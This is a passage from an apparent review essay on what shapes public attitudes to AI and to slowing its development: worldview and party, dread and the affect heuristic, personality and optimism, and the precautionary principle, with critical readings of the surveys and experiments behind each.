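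Another problem is that the final survey used only statements in favour of each value, because Kahan's condensed scale had proved unreliable in small pilot surveys when it mixed statements for and against. A respondent who tends to agree with any statement would therefore score high on both individualism and egalitarianism, and would probably also agree that people should use AI. There is some sign that this happened. Individualism and egalitarianism were much more strongly opposed among the students than among the public, and this difference shrank when the researchers removed inattentive respondents. But removing them made little difference to most other results, and techno-scepticism still predicted less support for AI even though agreeing with statements raised that score too.

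None of these explanations is clearly right. The wording problem is worrying because it could raise the coefficients for individualism, egalitarianism and risk aversion together, which is the pattern the study found. Even attentive respondents can tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Until someone repeats the study with balanced statements, the egalitarian result is a weak basis for predicting who will support AI.

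### How the students differed

The students were clearly less individualistic and less techno-sceptical than the public, and somewhat less risk-averse and more egalitarian. These gaps are moderate. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student would be less individualistic than a randomly chosen member of the public about two times in three. The students also leaned further left politically.

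The students were 1.17 points more supportive of using AI than the public on a five-point scale, and almost none of them opposed it. They also favored careful management slightly more, by 0.28 points. Despite their greater enthusiasm for AI, their views on government regulation were practically identical to the public's.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues considered whether the students had convinced themselves to believe in AI because their careers depended on it, but found only mixed evidence. For example, the students were much more positive than the public about the social benefits of self-driving cars, but slightly less positive about recommendation systems, which make the industry a lot of money. The researchers think the students' background and values may be the better explanation, since these mostly differ from the public's in ways that predict support for AI.

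The students' backgrounds explain their support for AI better than their values do. Going by the signs in the table, their lower techno-scepticism and higher egalitarianism should make them keener on AI, but their lower individualism and lower risk aversion should make them less keen. They were also younger, richer, better educated and mostly male, all of which were associated with support. They had chosen to take a course on AI, so some presumably liked it before they enrolled. Nationality may also have played a part, because more than a third of the students in the computer science programme were neither US citizens nor permanent residents. These differences are not a reliable guide to the people who build frontier models.

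### Evidence since ChatGPT

British data from after the release of ChatGPT point the other way on egalitarianism. In *BSA 42*, a British Social Attitudes report, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, about 1,080 people in each. For each of eight uses of AI, they subtracted a person's concern from the benefit that person saw, giving a score from −3 to +3. Scores were higher on the right for every use except driverless cars, which both groups disliked equally. The gap was 0.1 for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, but 0.7 for facial recognition by police and 0.8 for deciding who is eligible for welfare payments.

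One reason was that 23 per cent of the left-wing group worried that AI would discriminate in welfare decisions, compared with 8 per cent of the right-wing group. If left-wing Britons resemble Kahan's egalitarians, they don't seem to expect automated systems to reduce unfair hierarchies. The American finding was either partly an artefact or specific to that country and time.

Sippy and colleagues also found that people with authoritarian outlooks were much more favourable than libertarians to police use of facial recognition (1.6 against 0.7) and to AI that decides welfare eligibility (0.2 against −0.5). They were slightly more favourable to large language models and mental health chatbots, but more hostile to driverless cars (−0.9 against −0.4). Similarly, older and conservative Americans in 2021 were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of its use in predictive policing and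 autonomous weapons. The British gaps were widest for policing and welfare, where AI can add to the state's power over people, as Douglas's theory would predict. "Support for AI" therefore seems too broad for a worldview to predict consistently.

British opinion on regulation was much less divided. When researchers asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 76 per cent of the left and 70 per cent of the right chose laws that prohibit some uses and guide the rest, as did 77 per cent of libertarians and 67 per cent of authoritarians. Digital skills and income appeared to be more strongly related to these answers than politics was. But people already comfortable with AI have less reason to choose any of the options, so the question imperfectly measures support for regulation. It may also miss disagreement over how strict the laws should be.

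Broader values don't predict people's views of AI very well either. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a preprint based on provisional World Values Survey data, analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. It grouped respondents into eleven profiles by their values and social position, leaving out their opinions of AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49 to 62 per cent across the profiles. With a range that narrow, the profiles can explain less than 2 per cent of the variance in whether a person views AI favourably.

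Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor overall and among the leading predictors in every country. In *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), trust in science is also one of the main correlates of Americans' concern about AI. But optimism about technology is so close to optimism about AI that the link explains little. For some values, the direction of the association differed between profiles. Secular reasoning, for example, went with a favourable view of AI in one profile but seemed to go with an unfavourable view in a profile of people who trust institutions and join civic groups. A worldview may therefore have no fixed implication for AI, even if it matters a good deal within a particular group.

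### Has AI become a partisan issue?

President Donald Trump opposes slowing AI development for fear of giving China an advantage. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC before the 2026 midterm elections, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

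That looks like a partisan issue. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reporting a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, concluded that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". Expectations about work divided people more clearly, as those who thought AI would take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. (That may not be a cause, since a gloomy person will tend to expect both.)

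The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and exactly 75 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans say "too fast". Party then explains only about 7 per cent of the variance in the answers. Knowing a stranger's party would not help someone guess the stranger's answer, because "too fast" is the best guess for a Democrat and at least as good as any other for a Republican. A 25-point gap is large enough to matter in an election, but most of the disagreement is still within the parties.

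The parties also agree on some aims. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Majorities of both parties supported both aims. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and to competition with countries such as China, while Democrats gave more to the environment. Douglas and Wildavsky would expect roughly these differences between individualists and egalitarians, though party loyalty could also produce them.

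Neither party has united its supporters behind a position on AI. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans think their own party is better at handling it, and roughly three in ten in each party say that neither is. Prominent Republicans also disagree. Steve Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, while Trump resists even a slowdown. Republicans who want free markets might reasonably disagree about AI with those who want to protect a traditional social order, and a poll that records only party would not show this.

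It's also uncertain how much of this amounts to a strategy preference. Someone who says AI is developing "too fast" might want a treaty, stricter safety tests or just fewer chatbots at work. CBS News found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down, very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. It would be hard to slow down and stay ahead unless China slowed down too, so many respondents have probably not yet had to choose between a pause and acceleration.

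The partisan divide may be new. In the 2021 survey, conservatives were warier than liberals of using AI, but in 2026 Republicans were less worried than Democrats about its pace. This is only weak evidence that the sides have swapped, because the use of AI and its pace are separate issues and not every conservative is a Republican. A swap would, however, fit what happened with the HPV vaccine. If the same process is under way here, it is incomplete, since about half of Republicans still disagree with their president about the pace of AI.

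## Dread and other feelings in judgements of risk and benefit

Worldview and party account for only a small part of people's disagreement about AI, and feelings may account for more. In the nanotechnology research, gut reactions explained more of the variance in people's judgements than values did. Psychologists have studied how people react to particular hazards since the 1970s.

### The psychometric approach

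In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use the risks people already ran to infer which risks they accept. He concluded that people tolerate a risk about 1,000 times greater if they choose it, as drivers do, than if someone imposes it on them. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff instead asked people directly. In their psychometric approach, people rate many hazards on the same scales, and researchers look for patterns in the ratings.

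In one early study, experts, students and members of two civic organisations rated 30 activities and technologies on nine qualities, such as whether people run the risk voluntarily and whether it could kill many people at once. The groups gave similar ratings on average, and put nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale.

Many of these ratings are correlated, so researchers use factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces overlapping ratings with a few underlying scores. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) maps hazards on two of them. The first, dread, is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, three ratings that usually go together. The second, unfamiliarity, which Slovic called unknown risk, is high for new hazards whose effects are delayed or hard to observe and which science doesn't yet understand well. Nuclear reactors score high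 on both, while bicycles and swimming pools score low on both. Handguns score high on dread but low on unfamiliarity.

This map is probably too simple. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. The nine qualities together explained about 82 per cent of the variance in each source's average risk rating. But a single component resembling dread accounted for most of that, and the next one explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth. *Public health crisis as a stress test* reports a similar problem for COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, where the nine ratings didn't always group into dread and unfamiliarity.

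That 82 per cent shouldn't be compared with the few per cent that worldviews explain, because it concerns differences between hazards. Averaging the ratings removes the disagreement between people, so the map can't show why one person fears AI and her neighbour doesn't, though it can show why reactors frighten the public more than bicycles do.

### Where AI falls on the map

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in IT. Participants rated seven digital hazards, including malware, phishing, identity theft and generative AI. Generative AI was the only one that combined high dread with high unfamiliarity, as nuclear power does. Yet participants rated it and ordinary internet browsing as the least risky of the seven.

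Perceived risk rose with dread for every hazard, but its correlation with unfamiliarity, the quality that set AI apart, was generally weak. This may be part of the explanation. Participants were also comparing tools such as ChatGPT and DALL·E, which the questionnaire gave as examples, with having their passwords stolen, so their answers are a poor guide to how they would rate superintelligence.

Carbone and colleagues also sorted the participants into four groups, ranging from people who found digital threats manageable to people who found them both severe and poorly understood. But the groups were barely distinct, averaging 0.10 on a measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1. These workers are probably better described as spread along a range than as four types.

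Despite its name, dread measures more than feeling. Only one of the five dread items in the Italian survey asked about emotion, by having people rate each risk from "common" to "terrifying". The other four, which someone could answer calmly, asked whether people could control the harm, how many were exposed to it, whether it could kill and whether people ran the risk voluntarily.

### The affect heuristic

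Psychologists use "affect" to mean a feeling that something is good or bad. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both the risk and the benefit of a hazard from their overall feeling about it. They called this mental shortcut the affect heuristic.

The idea explains why people tend to see riskier activities as less beneficial. In reality, risk and benefit should tend to rise together, because societies ban dangerous activities that do nobody much good. Yet Alhakami and Slovic had found in 1994 that people who liked an activity tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, while people who disliked it did the reverse. Careful thinkers could produce the same pattern, though. For example, a person asked about the benefits of alcohol might subtract the harm before answering.

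Finucane and colleagues reasoned that hurried people have less time for such subtraction and must rely more on feeling. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate 23 hazards for risk and for benefit. About half the students could take as long as they liked, while the rest had 5.2 seconds per rating before the computer started beeping. Across students, the correlation between a hazard's rated risk and its rated benefit averaged −0.12 without the time limit and −0.37 with it. For alcohol, it was 0.07 without the limit and −0.71 with it, so hurried students who saw more benefit in drinking tended to see less danger in it.

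The evidence is weaker than those averages suggest. The link was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 hazards, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. The time pressure was also mild, since students under it took about 4.4 seconds per rating and the others took about 5.5. Neither group deliberated for long.

In the second experiment, more than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. One group read only that the risks were high, another that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high, and a fourth that the benefits were low. Students who read about nuclear power's good safety record and the federal regulators stationed at every plant lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their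 average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text described no benefits.

Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, changes in the two judgements correlated at −0.75. Individual students were less consistent. The texts shifted the intended judgement only half the time. When they did, the other judgement moved as predicted in 45 per cent of cases, stayed the same in 31 per cent and moved in the opposite direction in 23 per cent. Both judgements therefore moved as predicted in just under a quarter of all attempts.

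In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit for all three technologies. But telling people that a technology had few benefits didn't make them think it was riskier. In the original experiment, it hadn't done so for nuclear power or food preservatives either. If AI is similar, persuading people that it is overhyped won't necessarily make them more afraid of it.

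Neither experiment in 2000 measured feelings directly. The Oregon students also judged how beneficial each technology was "to US society as a whole", so a student who learned that reactors are safer than she thought could sensibly conclude, with no feeling involved, that the country gains more from them on balance. Finucane and colleagues concede that their results don't rule out such reasoning. Experiments on mood are more convincing. In 2014 Västfjäll and colleagues found that bad feelings with an unrelated cause strengthened the inverse link between the judged risks and benefits of everyday behaviours. Those feelings contained no information about the behaviours, so they can't have given anyone a reason to change their mind.

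### What "AI is dangerous" may mean

*Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes risk as feelings, a fast and instinctive reaction to danger, from risk as analysis, which uses logic and scientific deliberation. A rating of "very dangerous" can reflect either one. This matters for research on strategy preferences such as *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which treats perceived risk as a possible predictor of support for slowing AI down. If respondents are mostly reporting dislike of AI, their risk ratings and their support for a slowdown both express that dislike, and the researcher is using one to predict the other.

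People seem to see AI as less beneficial the riskier they think it is, as they usually do with other hazards. Gabbiadini (2024) describes AI's perceived social risk and perceived social value as two opposing dimensions. Yet the real risks and benefits of advanced AI may well rise together, since a system able to cure diseases could probably also do more harm. People who judge AI by an overall feeling will more often think it useful and safe, or useless and dangerous, so they seldom have to face the trade-off that makes it hard to choose between a pause and acceleration.

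Still, people feel differently about different AI risks. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to a 2025 summary by DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, participants were more concerned about immediate harms such as job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, and their concern about immediate harms stayed high even after they saw dramatic warnings. They may have thought extinction unlikely or found it too abstract to worry about, but asking people how concerned they are can't show which.

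### Telling felt risk from estimated risk

The obvious remedy is to ask people separately how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by a given date and how worried they are about it. Suppose two people both rate the danger of AI as 6 out of 7. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent but is very worried about it, while the other puts it at 40 per cent and worries little. Good evidence that the chance is 1 per cent should change the second person's rating much more than the first's.

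Researchers could also experimentally put some respondents in a bad mood, using a sad film unrelated to AI, and see whether their probability estimates rise. If so, feelings are influencing the estimates too. Repeating the time-pressure experiment with AI on the list of hazards would be inexpensive.

Studies of AI seldom collect both a probability of harm and a feeling from the same people. The Italian survey measured overall risk and dread separately, but not probabilities. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) came closer, with small convenience samples totalling 112 people in Germany and China. Each participant judged 15 of 71 short scenarios about AI's next decade for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. But they judged how likely each scenario was to happen, which for a new capability differs from how likely it is to hurt anyone.

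Their results do show why a study should measure benefit as well. Among the German participants, perceived benefit had a coefficient of 0.72 for overall value, and perceived risk had one of −0.34. Among the Chinese participants, the two were nearly equal in size, at 0.48 and −0.46. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study with a result similar to the German one, in which usefulness affected people's evaluations of AI more than fear of harm did. A survey that asks only about danger could therefore miss much of what makes people favour or oppose AI.

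*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the probabilities and consequences of harmful events are hard to model accurately. People's estimates also depend on who answers and how. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event, audience members put the likelihood of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, the mean was 16.2 per cent and the median 5 per cent.

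The Harvard researchers mention several likely reasons for the gap. People had chosen to attend the event, they ticked ranges instead of writing a number, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the meantime. Some of those who ticked "40–60%" may also have meant that they had no idea. Even an exact-looking number can express a feeling, since a frightened person may pick a high one.

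### When feelings are informative

These findings don't show that felt risk is mistaken. Most of the qualities behind dread are features of the hazard, such as whether the people exposed can control it and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. Expected deaths per year, the measure an engineer might use, leaves these features out, though they can matter a great deal. Engineers can improve the next car after a crash, but nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone. A person who dreads AI because its effects might be irreversible and beyond anyone's control is responding to the same considerations that Scher and colleagues cite in arguing for a halt.

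Feelings may also help people reason. Finucane and colleagues cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who argues that people learn over a lifetime to attach good and bad feelings to possible outcomes. In his account, brain damage that removes these feelings makes people's decisions worse.

But the same experiments show that feelings about a hazard like alcohol can respond to something unrelated to it, such as whether a computer is about to beep. Dread can also distort comparisons. Coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents have, yet people dread it less, and a country that closes its reactors and burns more coal may end up less safe. Few people have experienced anything like the AI catastrophe they fear, so their feelings may come from films or irritation with a chatbot as easily as from thinking about control.

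Researchers could test whether dread of AI tracks loss of control by telling some respondents that engineers had found a reliable way to shut down any AI system, and telling others something reassuring but irrelevant, such as that AI companies give generously to charity. If it does, dread should fall much more in the group told about the shutdown method. If dread falls equally in both groups, people are probably responding to how pleasant the news is. The psychometric map can't distinguish between these explanations, and *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for specific tasks, finds little systematic research on how people form their perceptions of its risks.

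## Optimism, anxiety and personality in attitudes to AI

Some of the dread people feel about AI may come from a general tendency to worry. Someone who worries about flying, money and her health may worry about AI too, while a more optimistic person may assume it will probably work out. Psychologists have long used questionnaires to measure such tendencies, and some have now compared the scores with people's attitudes to AI.

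### Expecting good things

Dispositional optimism is a general expectation that good things will happen. The psychologists Michael Scheier and Charles Carver published a questionnaire to measure it, the Life Orientation Test, in 1985. They revised it with Michael Bridges in 1994, partly because critics thought the original was too close to a measure of anxiety. The revised test has three optimistic statements ("In uncertain times, I usually expect the best"), three pessimistic ones ("If something can go wrong for me, it will") and four unscored fillers that disguise its purpose. Respondents rate each statement from 0 to 4, and the researcher reverses the scores for the pessimistic ones, so totals run from 0 to 24. Someone who agrees with every statement scores in the middle, which avoids the problem O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had with one-sided statements.

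Optimism scores are fairly stable. When people take the test twice within about three years, their scores usually correlate at about 0.6 to 0.8. In one group of middle-aged women the correlation over ten years was 0.71, so a woman who started one standard deviation above average would probably still be about 0.7 standard deviations above it a decade later. But the ten-year correlation was only 0.35 in a group first tested as new law students, so a person's optimism can change a good deal when their life changes.

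Unrealistic optimism differs from the general optimism measured by the Life Orientation Test because it concerns particular risks. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students how their chances of various events compared with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones, so at least some of them were wrong. A high score on the Life Orientation Test doesn't involve this mistake, because someone who expects life to go smoothly may well be right.

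Optimism about AI differs from general optimism because it is a belief about one technology. A researcher who expects AI to cure cancer may still be pessimistic about her own life.

Like gloom, optimism could raise or lower support for a pause, because an optimist might expect both advanced AI and a treaty restricting it to turn out well. The test's statements are also mostly about the respondent's own life, and people who expect their own lives to go well don't necessarily expect the same for humanity.

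### The Big Five

The most widely used classification of personality, the Big Five, has five dimensions. Openness to experience is curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness is being organised and diligent, extraversion is being outgoing and talkative, and agreeableness is being warm, cooperative and trusting. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety, low mood and irritability, and is the closest to what most people mean by an anxious temperament. A newer system called HEXACO adds a sixth dimension, honesty-humility. People who score high on it don't manipulate others or feel entitled to more than their share. These traits are about as stable as optimism, and are more stable in middle age than in youth.

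Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, point out that the same trait can predict liking one technology and avoiding another. Extraverts tend to like TikTok, which gives them an audience, while introverts may prefer self-service checkouts, which let them avoid conversation. AI can serve either purpose. A survey that asks about "AI" in general leaves each respondent to imagine a product, so extraversion is unlikely to have the same effect everywhere.

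### Willingness to take risks

General risk tolerance is a person's willingness to take risks across many areas of life. A long-running German household survey measures it with one question, in which people rate from 0 to 10 how prepared they are to take risks. A person's answers several years apart are moderately correlated, and people tend to become more cautious as they age.

Many economists prefer to measure risk-taking by watching what people do. They offer participants a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, or have them inflate an on-screen balloon that earns more money with each pump but pays nothing if it bursts. In 2017 the psychologist Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires, tasks like these and reports of risky habits such as smoking. Scores on the questionnaires agreed well enough to suggest a single underlying trait,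 which was very stable among 109 people who repeated the measures six months later, but they agreed only weakly with results from the tasks. In 2025 Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues combined data from 57 samples with more than half a million respondents, and similarly found that self-reports were more stable than behaviour in tasks and that different kinds of measure agreed poorly.

One reason is probably that a few choices over small sums are a noisy sample of anyone's behaviour. Another is that people answering a questionnaire can think back over their whole lives, while their results on the balloon task may depend on their mood or how quickly they get bored.

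How caution is measured matters for the argument that cautious people will favour a pause. The γ in Bostrom's model describes how much a person values extra years of life, and nobody can infer it from a questionnaire score. A study that measures caution with gambles may also reach a different conclusion about AI from one that uses self-reports. Both kinds of measure mostly concern risks people take for themselves. Whoever launches a dangerous AI takes a risk for everyone, and at unknown odds, which people may dislike for separate reasons. In the 2021 American survey, people who disliked everyday risks were, if anything, slightly keener on using AI than others who were equally sceptical of technology.

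### Agreeable people in America and Poland

In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) developed the ATTARI-12, a scale to measure how much people like AI. Its 12 statements cover what people think of AI, how they feel about it and whether they want to use it, and half are unfavourable to AI. When 150 German students took it twice, about a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.80.

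The team then gave the scale and several personality questionnaires to 298 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Agreeableness was the only Big Five trait that clearly predicted attitudes to AI. Its coefficient was 0.29, or about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, after controlling for age, gender and the other four traits. Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism did not predict these attitudes. People inclined to believe in conspiracies liked AI less (−0.22).

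The Big Five added 8 percentage points to the variance explained, and the full model explained 14 per cent. The usual adjustment for 11 predictors and fewer than 300 people lowers that to about 11 per cent. Stein and colleagues suggest that agreeable people focus on an invention's benefits and trust those who make it. This is plausible, but not all studies find a link between agreeableness and attitudes to AI.

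In December 2023 a polling company surveyed 1,024 Poles chosen to match the population on age, gender, education and place of residence. *The mediating role of positive orientation* (Talik, 2026) analysed 922 of the responses and excluded the other 102 as outliers. Respondents rated four statements about AI's effect on their lives, their work and humanity, and about whether they would use it. The table compares the two countries' simple correlations between each trait and a favourable attitude to AI.

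| Trait | United States (Stein and colleagues) | Poland (Talik) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | −0.07 | −0.11 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the American and Polish correlations for agreeableness. Given the sample sizes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.33 for the Americans and from −0.09 to 0.03 for the Poles. Poor measurement can't easily explain the difference either. The Polish questionnaire had only two questions per trait, and the alpha for some traits was as low as 0.45. If agreeableness was one of them, measurement error would have reduced a correlation of 0.22 to about 0.16, still well above what Talik found.

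The difference may be between the countries, or between people who do paid online tasks and everyone else. Removing a tenth of the Polish sample may also have removed the people with the most unusual personalities or opinions.

Poland is so far the exception to the pattern that agreeable people view AI more favourably. Schepman and Rodway found that agreeable people and conscientious people were more forgiving of AI's drawbacks. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023 for *P(doom) versus AI optimism* and also found that agreeable people took a more favourable view of AI's large-scale impact.

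### Anxious people

The results for neuroticism are smaller but more consistent. Anxious people liked AI slightly less in both columns of the table, although only the Polish correlation was statistically significant. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* also found that neurotic and lonely people viewed AI less favourably. Even in Poland, neuroticism by itself explained only about 1 per cent of the variance in attitudes.

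The direction of the relationship between neuroticism and attitudes to AI can change with the analysis. In the American sample of 298 people, the simple correlation was −0.07, but the coefficient became 0.10 once the model controlled for the other traits and conspiracy beliefs. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Neurotic people in that sample were much less agreeable than others (a correlation of −0.53), so their lower agreeableness may account for their slight dislike of AI. Still, a reviewer who counted positive and negative results could classify this sample as either.

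Anxiety may also affect fear of AI more than it affects acceptance. Talik cites research by Sindermann and colleagues that measured the two separately and found that neuroticism was associated with more fear, while openness and agreeableness were associated with more acceptance. A nervous person might use a chatbot every day but worry about it, and she would score somewhere in the middle of a scale that runs from dislike to enthusiasm.

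Findings on extraversion conflict badly. Schepman and Rodway found that introverts were more positive about AI, and Park and Woo linked extraversion to negative emotions about it, but Ammer and colleagues found that extraverts were more positive. In the table, extraversion makes almost no difference. Some of these studies used different questions about AI and people in different countries, so they may all be right about their own samples, but nobody could use them to predict an extravert's opinion in a new sample.

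### Does a positive outlook explain the rest?

Talik comes closest to testing dispositional optimism. The Polish respondents completed the Positivity Scale, which measures "positive orientation", a general tendency to see the good in oneself and one's life. Positive orientation had a correlation of 0.15 with a favourable attitude to AI, higher than that of any Big Five trait. A person one standard deviation more positive than average scored about 1.3 points higher on the AI attitude scale, which runs from 4 to 40.

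Positive orientation combines optimism with self-esteem and satisfaction with life. People who expect good things in general may also expect good things of AI. Alternatively, people with comfortable lives may have less to fear from a technology that could disrupt other people's lives, which would be a sensible judgement about their circumstances and have little to do with optimism. The Life Orientation Test would separate these explanations better, though not completely, since comfortable people may also have good reason to expect more good things.

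Talik also argues that positive orientation explains why neurotic people like AI less. Each extra point of neuroticism went with an attitude 0.35 points less favourable, or 0.17 points among people with the same positive orientation. The best estimate is therefore that positive orientation accounts for about half of the relationship. Talik concludes that it accounts for all of it because the remaining 0.17 wasn't statistically significant, but a result can miss significance and still be well above zero.

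It is also doubtful that neuroticism affects attitudes to AI through positive orientation. Someone who often feels low will tend to report less satisfaction with life, so the neuroticism and positive orientation scales partly measure the same mood. The survey took all the measurements in the same week, so it can't show which came first.

### Fear of a takeover

A person's general liking for AI is weak evidence of whether they expect a disaster. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* comes closer to measuring that expectation. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity. The survey instead measured agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", which reflects felt risk more than estimated risk. Most participants disagreed with these statements.

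Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that researchers randomly assigned half the participants to talk to ChatGPT or one of two companion chatbots for at least ten minutes before the survey. The study's abstract doesn't list any effect of these conversations among its findings. The random assignment could only show how a chat affects people's opinions. The researchers did not assign personality traits, so the links between those opinions and agreeableness or neuroticism are correlations.

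In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) asked whether ChatGPT is a danger to humanity. Their first sample was 472 Serbian adults with an average age of 25, nearly three-quarters of them women. Extraverted women were less likely to see ChatGPT as a danger (a coefficient of −0.17), while extraversion made no clear difference among men. The researchers didn't test whether this difference between the sexes was larger than chance would produce.

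They then surveyed 112 Germans and another 117 Serbs. This time extraversion didn't predict the belief in either country. No personality trait did among the Germans, and among the Serbs openness mattered only in combination with knowledge of AI. Because the samples were small, they analysed men and women together, which could have hidden an effect found only in women.

The HEXACO questionnaire had only four statements per trait, and in the first sample its alphas ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. Jovančević and colleagues reply that alpha is a harsh test of very short scales and that the statements within each trait were correlated enough to be usable. Still, scores this noisy will hide some real effects. The analysis could also produce false ones, because the first model allowed roughly a hundred paths for each sex, including those for ideology and knowledge of AI, and about five would look significant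 by chance even if none were real. The researchers call their results exploratory.

A negative attitude to AI in general was the one predictor that worked in every sample. People with this attitude were more likely to call ChatGPT a danger to humanity, with coefficients between 0.46 and 0.56. The two opinions are nearly the same, so this result shows little about personality, but the coefficients for the traits are small by comparison.

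### Liking AI is not a view on a pause

None of these scales measures views on what should happen to AI development. The closest item in the ATTARI-12 is "I look forward to future AI developments". In *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians*, a survey of doctors with intensive care experience, 69 per cent agreed with this statement, but a doctor could agree with it and still support a ban on superintelligence.

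The same trait can go with both liking AI and wanting it strictly regulated. In a survey from 2018 and 2019, 47,951 New Zealand adults said how far they supported "strict regulation limiting the development and use of Artificial Intelligence". Agreeable people supported it slightly more than others (a coefficient of 0.06), although agreeable Americans in the later studies liked AI more. Agreeable people may think well of the technology but also want rules that protect others from it. The difference could also come from the country or the date, as the New Zealanders answered years before ChatGPT was released.

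New Zealanders high in neuroticism were also slightly more in favour of strict regulation (0.02), and those high in openness were slightly less so (−0.05). With so many respondents, even a coefficient of 0.02 was statistically significant, but it is too small to matter much. All the personality traits together explained 1.6 per cent of the variance. This is probably the best evidence on personality and AI policy in a general population, and it suggests that knowing someone's personality is almost useless for guessing whether they want AI restricted. It doesn't settle whether personality predicts support for a pause, since a person can favour strict regulation because it would let development continue. The result also may not hold in unusual groups such as AI safety researchers.

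It is hard to find a study that gave the same people the Life Orientation Test and a question about slowing AI. Such a study would be cheap to run, because researchers could add the test's six scored statements and a question on general risk tolerance to an existing poll, then ask respondents to choose between a halt, faster development and letting AI companies set the pace. They should also ask how likely respondents think AI is to cause a catastrophe, to see whether optimists favour faster development because they expect less harm or for some other reason.

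If optimism correlates with support for a pause at about 0.1, as these studies suggest, the poll would need nearly 800 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Stein and colleagues had 298 in their personality study, and Jovančević and colleagues had 112 in Germany. Studies that small will usually miss a real effect of this size, and the effects that do reach significance will tend to look larger than they are.

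## Precautionary and proactionary attitudes to new technology

Personality is a poor predictor of who wants AI restricted. A person's general attitude to new technology may be a better one, since it is more closely related to AI. People with a precautionary attitude think a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe, while those with a proactionary attitude think it should go ahead unless someone has shown it to be harmful. Campaigners have turned both attitudes into written principles, mostly with chemicals, crops and medicine in mind.

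### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation, but it doesn't require anyone to ban anything.

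The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, activists, treaty negotiators and scholars, convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN). Their statement, which appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It doesn't require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cheap, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The participants complained that existing policies gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had hurt them.

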